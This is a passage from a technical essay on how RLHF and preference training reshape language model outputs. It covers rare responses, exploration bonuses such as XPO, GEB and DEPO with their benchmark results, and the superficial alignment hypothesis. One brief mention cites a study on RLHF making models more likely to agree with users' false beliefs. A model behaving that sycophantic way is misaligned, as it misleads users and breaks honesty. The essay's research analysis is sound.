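PPO can do better than this because it accumulates changes over many rounds, but it starts slowly when the better type of response is rare. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of that type, whose current probability is $p$. At the start of training, the slope of the objective with respect to that number is $p(1-p)$ times the reward advantage. With a 1-point advantage, the slope is 0.25 at a probability of one half and about 0.000001 at one in a million, so the average push towards the better type is about 250,000 times weaker in the second case.

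In an actual run, this push is weak on average because nearly every batch contains no example of the response and so provides no direct reason to favour it. Training has to run for a very long time before a batch happens to include one. Xie and colleagues prove a theorem about how badly this passive exploration can fail in online DPO.

### Does a zero probability stay zero?

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue from the formula that RLHF amplifies abilities a base model already has but "does not create entirely new capabilities". They count a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The best policy reweights the reference model's responses, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, however good the reward model is.

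Zero times any finite number is zero, but a language model does not give any text a probability of exactly zero. Its final step, called a *softmax*, raises $e$ to the power of the network's score for each token, then divides each result by the sum of them all. This gives every token with a finite score a positive probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too.

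Under Lv and colleagues' definition of capacity, every language model can already answer every question, even a network with random weights. If that network chose evenly among the tokens in Muse Glimmer's vocabulary, it would produce any particular 100-token proof with a probability of about 1 in 10^530. It would be strange to say that the network can prove a theorem and that training merely amplifies this ability. Since the definition counts even this network as capable, we can't use it to determine whether a trained model has learned anything new.

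A response can have a probability of exactly zero when developers restrict the sampling. For example, many systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which makes any response that needs one of those tokens impossible. But the zero comes from the sampling settings, and training on other responses may later raise the discarded token's probability above the cutoff.

The formula allows training to reach any policy that gives every response some probability, provided the reference model does too. Setting the reward to $\beta\log\big(\pi_{\text{target}}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ makes the weights add up to 1 and makes $\pi_{\text{target}}$ the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, and they explicitly assume that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. Writing down such a reward requires knowing which responses deserve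 it, and a real reward model gets that knowledge from judges. Training is also limited in practice by how large the reward differences are, how small β is and how many samples it can use.

Lv and colleagues use their argument to explain why, in earlier experiments, a base model given enough attempts could solve the problems that its RLVR-trained version solved. Those experiments drew a limited number of samples, so an argument about exact zeros cannot explain their results. Lv and colleagues' own experiments instead test a new training loss. They trained Mistral-7B on about 64,000 pairs of responses in which GPT-4, not a person, had picked the better one. DPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 32.3 to 36.5, and the new loss raised it to 40.2. Such gains could come from making familiar answers more reliable or from learning to solve new problems,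 and the scores alone don't show which.

Wu and colleagues give a more useful definition of access, in which a question is accessible if the total probability of all the model's correct responses is above some small threshold. Training can then make a question accessible even if every correct response already had some probability. Whether a question counts as accessible depends on the threshold. In one of their comparisons, on hard graph-colouring puzzles, an RLVR-trained model called ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. The gain would therefore look like a large new ability to a user who gets one answer, even though a researcher with 2,048 samples would see that training had made an existing ability more reliable.

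The zero-probability argument contains a sound intuition. Wu and colleagues doubt that RLVR could give advanced reasoning to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and they are surely right. But the likely reasons are that correct reasoning would be extremely rare in its samples, though not impossible, and that the network may be too limited to represent it.

### Twenty steps in a row

A response can be rare because it contains an idea that the model almost never produces, or because it is a long sequence of ordinary steps that the model almost never gets all right in a single attempt.

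Steven Byrnes gives an example of the second kind in discussing RLVR. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, or 1 in 10^20. A computer sampling a billion attempts per second would need about 2,200 years to have an even chance of seeing a success. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%.

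In any feasible number of samples, the base model scores zero, while the trained model succeeds more than a third of the time. Byrnes doesn't consider this a new solution path, because the base model already took each correct step one time in ten. Researchers who define novelty by what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts would call it new, even though the steps were familiar. Mathematicians likewise call a proof new even if each of its inferences is standard.

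Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether "strategy" refers to the steps or to the whole sequence. The distinction affects what training has to discover. A step that appears one time in ten is common enough for training to reinforce, provided that something rewards it before the model can complete the whole sequence. Training cannot reinforce an idea that never appears in the samples.

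If a model has a 10% chance of getting each step right and is rewarded only for complete solutions, training on a 20-step problem alone won't help, because the model will never solve it. But easier problems may use the same kinds of steps. The model will solve a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for ordinary sampling to find a solution. If practice on short problems raises the chance of getting each step right to 50%, the model will solve the 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. At 80% per step, it will succeed 1.2% of the time, which is often enough to train on the problem directly.

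Preference judgments offer another approach, because a judge can compare two failed attempts. If each step has a 10% chance of being correct, an attempt contains two correct steps on average, but there is about an even chance that at least one of 16 attempts contains five or more. A judge who can recognise correct steps would prefer that attempt, and a reward model trained on such choices could reward progress long before any attempt succeeds. The Hopper learned its backflip this way. Whether it works for a long argument depends on whether the judge can tell an attempt with five correct steps from one with two, and doesn't simply choose the one that sounds more confident.

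With β = 0.1, the formula's penalty for raising the success rate from 1 in 10^20 to 36% would be about 4.5 reward points on each successful response, or 0.225 points for each of the 20 steps. The best policy would make that change only if complete solutions scored roughly 4.5 points above everything else. A strong penalty can therefore prevent a long sequence from becoming reliable even when every step in it is easy to find.

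### What the formula omits

The derivation treats each prompt separately and assumes that training can give any response any probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call this an "idealized unparameterized problem" in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they use the same solution to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A real policy is a network with one set of weights for all prompts, so changing its response to one prompt also changes its responses to others.

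This can help a model learn a strategy that it rarely uses on the prompt where it matters. For example, a model might hardly ever suggest removing a stuck ring with thread to someone who asks about a swollen finger, but suggest it quite often to someone who mentions having only a sewing kit. If judges reward the suggestion in the second case, training may also make it more likely in the first, because the same weights produce both answers. The short problems in the 20-step example help for the same reason. A calculation that treats each prompt separately will underestimate what training can do here.

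Because a model's abilities share weights, training can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. The third version of Llama 2, for example, became worse at rhyming. Wu and colleagues found many such losses under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model and its base model up to thousands of attempts at each question, and counted the questions that each model solved at least once. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

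We would not expect this from the formula. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns 0, the best policy has higher odds of success than the reference model on every question. Sampling luck would explain some gains and losses, but it would not alone make losses more than three times as common. On one set of leg-counting puzzles, the base model solved 4% on a single attempt and ProRL solved 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. The formula applies to prompts used in training, and it assumes unlimited optimisation and a network flexible enough to treat each prompt separately. None of these conditions holds when a small network is given a new puzzle.

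Korbak and colleagues note a related problem, that the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Training then aims for the closest policy the network can represent. They separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, so a developer who dislikes the result has to work out whether the target or the approximation was at fault.

Training also usually stops before it reaches the best policy. Shapira and colleagues point out that PPO approximates this policy only near convergence and with a sufficiently expressive network, but the developers Karpathy describes stop early to avoid overoptimisation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. At the same distance, a policy trained with the penalty scores higher on the reward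 model but has no higher true quality. PPO also restrains the policy by limiting how far it moves in each update.

When developers stop training early, we can no longer calculate from β how common a rare response has become. In the example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the one-in-10,000 response 69% of the time. If training ends when the response's odds have grown a hundredfold, the model will give it about 1% of the time, and most users will never see it.

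## Can preference training be made to explore deliberately?

If the starting model almost never gives the best response, a training run that relies on ordinary sampling may end without finding it. Xie and colleagues construct a small example in which online DPO fails for this reason, and change the DPO loss so that the policy tries responses it would otherwise miss. Several teams have since proposed alternatives and found faults in the earlier methods.

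### A failure with two responses

The example has one prompt and two possible responses, "thread" and "soap", named after the two ways to remove a stuck ring. Thread has a reward of 1 and soap a reward of ½, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a judge prefers thread 62% of the time. The reference model gives thread with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 518 at β = 0.02.

Training starts from the reference model, so in nearly every round, both responses that online DPO draws are soap. The DPO loss compares the winner with the loser, and when the two are identical it equals log 2 for every policy. Its gradient is then zero, so the policy doesn't change, and the next round is just as unlikely to draw two different responses.

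Proposition 2.1 of the paper shows that, for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO can keep failing for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This limit is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The chance of failing for that long is about 37%, and throughout the failure the policy scores at least 1/8 of a point below the best policy on the training objective. The KL penalty does not prevent success, since at β = 0.02 the best policy would answer "soap" only about once in 140 million responses.

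Xie and colleagues choose a different reference model for each β. When β falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the chance of drawing thread falls from 1 in 518 to 1 in 268,000, which is why the number of rounds grows so quickly. With a fixed reference model, lowering β would not make thread any harder to draw. The proposition shows that a small β makes some responses worth finding even though they are too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

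The example also removes most of what might help a real model. It has only one prompt, so the policy cannot learn about thread from related questions. Training may choose only between the reference model and the best policy. Two real answers that recommend soap would differ in wording, so a judge's choice between them would still teach the policy something, though perhaps only how to write a better answer about soap.

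### How XPO tries the untried

Xie and colleagues' remedy is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy and the reference model each answer the same prompt.
2. A judge picks the better answer, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. Training fits a new policy by minimising the DPO loss on the whole dataset plus an exploration term:

$$L_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

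Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the reference model's answer in round $i$, and α sets the strength of the term. The logarithm falls as the probability falls, so a policy can reduce its loss by making the reference model's answers less likely.

In the two-response example, the first round will probably compare "soap" with "soap", so the DPO loss again cannot separate the two candidate policies. The new exploration term separates them by favouring the policy that rarely answers "soap". In the second round, that policy answers "thread" while the reference model answers "soap", and a judge compares the two. If "thread" wins often enough, the DPO loss also favours that policy. If judges dislike "thread", their choices accumulate in the DPO loss until they outweigh the exploration term.

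This follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means acting as if untried options are as good as the evidence allows. The learner gets a high reward if they are that good, and otherwise learns something that improves its next choice.

It may not be obvious why making soap less likely counts as optimism. Write $V$ for the best score that any policy can achieve on the KL-penalised objective. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives, for every response $y$,

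$$V = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the reference model answers soap 99.9% of the time, a candidate policy does so 1% of the time, and β = 0.1. The candidate can be the best policy only if $V$ is 0.46 higher than soap's reward. Lowering soap's probability therefore amounts to assuming that a better answer exists. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favors one that implies a higher $V$.

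The exploration term does not identify the better response. With only two options, any probability taken from soap must go to thread. A language model has many possible responses, so the probability could go to thread, a bad idea or gibberish, depending on how the network generalises from earlier comparisons.

### What good coverage buys

Guarantees for passive methods depend on how well the reference model covers the responses that a good policy would give. XPO's guarantee depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy under consideration. In the example, a fair coin flip between thread and soap gives each response at least half the probability that any policy could give it, so the coverability is at most 2. At β = 0.02, the reference model gives thread only 1/518 of the probability that the best policy gives it.

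XPO needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the coverability and to the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Halving the permitted shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. This is much better than having to wait longer the rarer the best response is. But coverability could be as large as the number of possible texts. It is small only if the candidate policies have a lot in common, and nobody has shown that a large language model's possible policies do.

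The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss. The exploration term makes this loss non-convex, so training may reach a poor solution instead, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks. Their theorem therefore bounds the number of judgments needed, but not the computation needed to use them.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* centers on this distinction, studying algorithms that can learn about the base model only by sampling from it. Such an algorithm can work with few judgments even when coverage is poor, but poor coverage sets a minimum on its running time. A developer whose model almost never suggests thread may need only a few people to judge the suggestion, but finding it still takes a lot of computation.

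### Other measures of uncertainty

An earlier approach explores by choosing which of the language model's responses to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues fit a reward model that also represents its uncertainty. Their best method draws two plausible versions of the reward model at random and selects for comparison the response that each one scores highest. The method reached a given quality with far fewer comparisons than passive selection. As Xie and colleagues point out, however, the language model is never updated, so the method can choose only among responses that the model already samples.

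*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduces SELM, which came out at almost the same time as XPO. SELM adds optimism when fitting the reward, then rewrites the problem so that developers can train the policy directly, as in DPO. In practice, its exploration term has the same form as XPO's. The paper reports consistent improvements over its starting models, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on two tests of chat quality.

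Cen and colleagues proposed value-incentivised preference optimization (VPO) in 2024. As Li and Yan (2025) describe it in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, VPO draws two responses from the current policy and has a judge compare them. It then looks for a reward model that fits all the comparisons well and under which the best policy has a high value. The next policy is the best one for that reward model. Since comparisons show only differences between rewards, VPO measures value relative to the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy*.

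A more direct approach is to count. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, start with a standard bonus for uncertain options and show that, when every prompt and response has its own entry in a finite table, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the pair has appeared in the data and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, a new response earns a bonus of 1, one seen 3 times earns 0.5, and one seen 99 times earns 0.1.

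Exact counts don't work for paragraphs, because almost every paragraph is new. Bai and colleagues instead estimate the count with a small network attached to the language model. Each time a response enters the data, they assign it new random values of +1 or −1 and train the network to predict them. The network can learn the values exactly for a response seen once, but for one seen many times, its best prediction is the average of all the values assigned, which is close to zero. Smaller predictions therefore indicate more familiar responses. Similar responses produce similar predictions, so a rewording of the soap answer should count as partly familiar. Whether the thread method counts as new depends on whether the network separates methods from wording.

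In these methods, the policy that explores is also the policy in training. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) separates the two roles. To collect data, the algorithm chooses a policy whose comparisons with the previous round's model are as uncertain as possible. It then trains the main policy cautiously, maximising improvement over the previous model under the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons. The model intended for users therefore doesn't have to adopt an unusual response before a judge has seen it.

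### A bonus that cancels

The usual theoretical form of the exploration bonus adds the best attainable value, $V$, to the objective for fitting the reward model. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this form does not encourage exploration.

A reward model can collect the whole bonus by adding a constant to every reward, which raises $V$ without changing the predicted comparisons or the best policy. In fact, it can do nothing else. All the reward functions that make a given policy optimal have the form

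$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c$$

and for each of them $V = c$. The bonus rewards a large $c$ and has no effect on which policy training selects.

Li and Yan's description of VPO contains a way out, because it subtracts the calibration policy's average reward. If the reference model is the calibration policy, the constant cancels and the bonus becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

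This is XPO's exploration term, apart from a constant. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy moves away. Li and colleagues accept that XPO, SELM and VPO encourage exploration as implemented, because each departs from the simple theoretical form. Their objection applies to that form, and is more serious for developers who replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. With several such measures, the uncalibrated bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so it pulls the policy back toward that model.

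Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family of formulas that avoids this. Each version rewards the policy for lowering the probability of responses the reference model gives, for example with a bonus of $-\pi(y)$ or $1/\pi(y)$. The team calculates the bonus only on responses that lost their comparisons, so that training doesn't make winning responses less likely. They treat a response as unexplored if the reference model rarely gives it. This is easy to compute but ignores what the judges have already seen, so a response can count as unexplored even if it lost 50 comparisons in the last round.

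### Comparisons that teach little

Li and Yan object to how VPO chooses which responses to compare. Consider three responses, A with a reward of 1 and B and C with a reward of 0. The reference model produces each a third of the time, and VPO's calibration policy always produces A. Until a judge has compared A with another response, the rewards of B and C relative to A are very uncertain, so optimism makes the policy favour B and C. VPO draws both responses from that policy, so the judge compares B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A.

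Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this lasts for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the model allows. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The exploration bonus caused this by driving the policy away from the best response. The reference model gave that response a third of the time, so poor coverage was not the cause.

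Comparing each new response with one from the reference model, as XPO's theory recommends, has a different weakness, which is that it can make it hard to tell which of two very good responses is better. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response worth 0, while two rare responses are worth 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 10-point response loses to the common one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the 8-point response about once in 3,000. Finding out which is better would take thousands of these comparisons, though a judge comparing the two directly would pick the 10-point response 88% of the time. Li and Yan's formal result for this case is weaker, since it proves only a 1-in-64 chance of a small but lasting loss.

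Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it, and using the current policy for calibration. As training improves both policies, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. They prove the total loss grows only polynomially with the features of the problem. But the bound includes the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for paragraph-length responses.

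Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide some experimental support for the concern about reference responses. In one test of their own method, they compared two ways to choose response pairs. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference model. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

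Lopsided comparisons also explain why the number of comparisons required by XPO's guarantee grows with $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. This factor is 55 if the range is 1 and about 485 million if the range is 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces SE-POPO to remove this exponential factor. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues measure success by the probability that the policy's response wins a comparison, and their bonus is the predicted win probability against a sampled opponent. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a response that is already almost certain to win gains little from a higher reward.

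### Bonuses estimated from too little data

Zhang and colleagues argue that these bonuses are also hard to estimate. The formulas for the bonuses average over every response the current policy might produce, but developers have only the responses that judges have already compared. If the response "thread" loses its first two comparisons by chance, the policy may almost stop producing it, and judges may never see it often enough to correct the mistake.

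The DEPO method records which kinds of comparison the data already cover. It represents each response by 512 numbers taken from the frozen reference model's internal state, and each comparison by the difference between its two responses. A comparison gets a larger bonus if this difference points in a direction that earlier comparisons have rarely covered. In the simplest case, the uncertainty is 1 for a new direction and 0.1 after 99 comparisons along it. This matches the count-based formula, except that DEPO counts comparisons along a direction instead of individual responses.

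DEPO seems to spread the data out. On a measure where 100% means the comparisons cover all 512 directions in a network's internal state equally, DEPO's comparisons reached 81%, compared with 73% for plain DPO and 75% for XPO. But a direction may not correspond to a strategy, because tone, length and format can also create differences in the internal state.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments below compare exploration methods with online DPO over repeated rounds. AlpacaEval 2 scores a model by its win rate against a fixed opponent, with GPT-4 comparing their answers. The other two tests use mathematics and programming problems.

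| Study and method | Starting model | Judge during training | Test | DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | Preference model | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Li and colleagues, three versions of GEB | Llama-3-8B SFT | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.7 | 24.9, 26.1, 28.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, XPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 |
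| Zhang and colleagues, SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DEPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 41.6 |
| Li and colleagues, three versions of GEB | Qwen2.5-7B | Answer checker | OlympiadBench, 16 attempts | 57.8 | 64.6 to 65.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DEPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Test cases | LiveCodeBench (medium), 1 attempt | 14.5 | 18.8 |

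Models or programs, rather than people, compared the responses in all of these training runs, so any saving in human effort is an inference. The reward models may also have misjudged the unusual responses that exploration produced.

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are mostly small. Xie and colleagues warn that changing a training run's random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than XPO's gain of 2. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain for XPO with less reported variation. But when Li and colleagues used a reward model to compare each trained model with its starting model, XPO's win rate was 1.3 points above DPO's for Mistral and 0.7 points below it for Llama. The choice of bonus matters less than the rest of the set-up. All three teams began with the same Llama-3-8B SFT model, yet their plain DPO scores ranged from 25.7 to 36.1.

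DEPO's 1.4-point lead over SE-POPO on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to explain. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues scaled the uncertainty to about 0.02 for a typical comparison and added it to the quantity inside a sigmoid function. The uncertainty comes from a frozen model, so training cannot change it, and it can affect the update only by changing the sigmoid's slope. Adding 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%. This seems too small to account for the lead, so differences in tuning or chance may be partly responsible.

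The XPO experiment also departs from its theory. It used β = 0.1, which is outside the range of Proposition 2.1, and drew both responses from the current policy, which in theory can prevent exploration when β is small. Both the XPO and SE-POPO teams set the exploration weight to zero in the last of three rounds. The SE-POPO team chose the weights for the earlier rounds, for both SE-POPO and XPO, by performance on AlpacaEval, so AlpacaEval is not an independent test of that team's results.

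### Fewer comparisons or new abilities?

Most of these papers claim *sample efficiency*, meaning that they reach the same quality with fewer comparisons or generated responses. Xie and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison with Llama-3-8B-Flow-Final, an earlier model whose developers generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. Xie and colleagues generated only two per prompt for XPO. Their model scored higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (27.2 versus 23.1), but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.4 versus 31.7). Plain DPO with two responses per prompt also beat the earlier model on Arena-Hard, scoring 24.9, so much of the apparent saving did not require an exploration bonus.

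A higher win rate in chat may only mean that the model gives its familiar good answers more reliably. Responses from GEB-trained models were less probable under the reference model, as intended, but hardly more varied in wording. About 84% of their four-word sequences were distinct, almost the same as for DPO.

The mathematics experiment comes closer to testing for new abilities. Li and colleagues began with about 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, leaving 12,000. They then trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. When each model had 16 attempts per problem, the GEB models scored 7 to 8 percentage points higher than the DPO model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and 5 to 6 points higher on AIME 2025, another competition. These gains therefore reflect more than greater reliability on the first try.

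Even so, the correct answers need not have been very rare. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of remaining after the two-attempt filter, and ordinary sampling has the same chance of finding a correct answer to it within 16 attempts. That 10% rate is far higher than the 1-in-268,000 chance of the response in Xie and colleagues' example. The published comparison also omits results for Qwen2.5-7B before training. DPO may have reduced the range of problems the model could solve, in which case GEB might only have prevented some of that loss.

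## How much of what preference training changes is style?

Most of the exploration experiments scored chat models by win rate. A response can win a comparison because it gives better advice, or because it is longer, tidier or more confident. If preference training mainly changes style, a higher win rate is weak evidence that a model has found better strategies.

### A hypothesis from 1,000 examples

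The argument that preference training mostly changes style starts with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training, or alignment, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the base model was trained on many kinds of text, and alignment gets it to produce the kind a helpful assistant would write.

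If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMa base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared one style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's responses equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

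A strong base model evidently needs little further training to be competitive in chat. But LIMA and DaVinci003 come from different base models, and LIMA itself had no preference training, so we can't tell from the experiment what preference training would have added.

### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

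The token chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The team called the other 7.8% of positions "shifted". Words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember" were common there, while facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one example, given the opening "Thank you for asking!", the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

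The team compared three tuned models with their base models. Llama-2-Chat had gone through SFT and then RLHF, whereas Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only had SFT. In every pair, fewer than 8% of tokens were shifted, and many of the shifted words were the same across pairs. Since SFT alone produced much the same pattern in two of the models, it may explain most of the shift in Llama-2-Chat as well. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require comparing Llama-2-Chat with its own SFT version.

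Lin and colleagues also tried to get assistant-like answers from base models without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three worked examples in the style of a chat assistant. GPT-4 scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 out of 5 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the RLHF version. The 7-billion-parameter base model did slightly worse than its RLHF version, averaging 4.33 compared with 4.47.

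With plainly written examples and no general instructions, the smaller base model scored only 3.18. Its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 under URIAL. Even its score for factual accuracy rose under URIAL, from 3.56 to 4.16. The better prompt may have made the answers more accurate, or GPT-4 may have rated them higher because of their presentation.

### Why a few tokens can matter

Counting shifted tokens can badly understate a change of strategy. Suppose training leads a model to recommend thread instead of soap for a stuck ring. Once the answer contains the word "thread", the base model may predict nearly all the rest. Lin and colleagues' method might then find one shifted token in a 100-token answer, although the advice is completely different.

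This comparison also makes the base model's task much easier, because the base model is given everything the tuned model has already written. If an answer has eight shifted tokens and the base model gives each of them a 5% chance, then generating on its own it would produce all eight about once in 26 billion attempts, even if it always got the other tokens right.

A few tokens can account for a large part of RLVR's effect on accuracy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba had the base model Qwen2.5-32B solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Wherever its predictions differed from those of an RLVR-trained version by more than a set amount, the trained model supplied the next token. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. The reverse substitution, with about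 29 tokens from the base model, lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

Many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a reader. Most of the trained model's preferred tokens were also among the base model's top three. This fits the idea that training selects among familiar options, though that selection still tripled the number of correct answers.

The kinds of words that change are no more reliable than the number of words for judging how much of the change is style. Lin and colleagues count "sorry" and "cannot" as stylistic, but these words often begin a refusal, and whether a model helps someone with a dangerous request is a matter of substance.

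### What the critics dispute

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim that a small number of examples is enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes in mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. But all of this training was SFT, so the result concerns later training in general, not preference training in particular.

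In his RLHF Book, Lambert objects more broadly that a few thousand examples can improve scores on chat tests, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on other reasoning tests. He thinks most of a finished model's potential comes from its base model, but that drawing it out takes a lot of work. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training while changing little of the pretraining.

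Lambert nevertheless describes the preference stage as "largely about *style*", with a smaller gain in capabilities. He mostly objects to applying the hypothesis to SFT and RLVR, so the hypothesis could still be roughly right about RLHF.

### Superficiality measured in bits

Part of the dispute comes from the word "superficial", which Zhou and colleagues did not define precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a length. Let $T$ be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

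$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one with it.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the team built several kinds of programs and used their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length. Some contain a prompt, some contain data for fine-tuning the model, and some contain a small set of extra weights. The model compresses the prompts and data. Text that it predicts with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so predictable text takes very few bits.

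Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A 545-byte program (4,358 bits) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

The team then compared base models with fully post-trained ones. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs larger than about 1.25 kilobytes. Post-training had therefore made good performance much easier to elicit, though part of this effect may come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers had included in the post-training data. The comparison covers all the post-training stages together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

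Because the definition includes the target score, the continued improvement with more data that Raghavendra and colleagues found doesn't refute the hypothesis. A short program may take a model to 72%, while the last few points need far more information. The definition also puts evidence from small datasets, small weight changes and short prompts on one scale. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had counted knowledge as superficial only if adjusting a model's final layer was enough to reach it, and found that mathematics needed more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to single out that layer, and found that training it alone gave neither short programs nor high accuracy.

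But a short program can change content rather than style. "Recommend the thread method for stuck rings" changes the advice in fewer than 50 bytes. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. Picking out a response that a model gives once in a million samples takes about 20 bits, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. An approach can therefore be superficial in this sense and still be too rare for a training run that explores passively to find.

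### Longer answers

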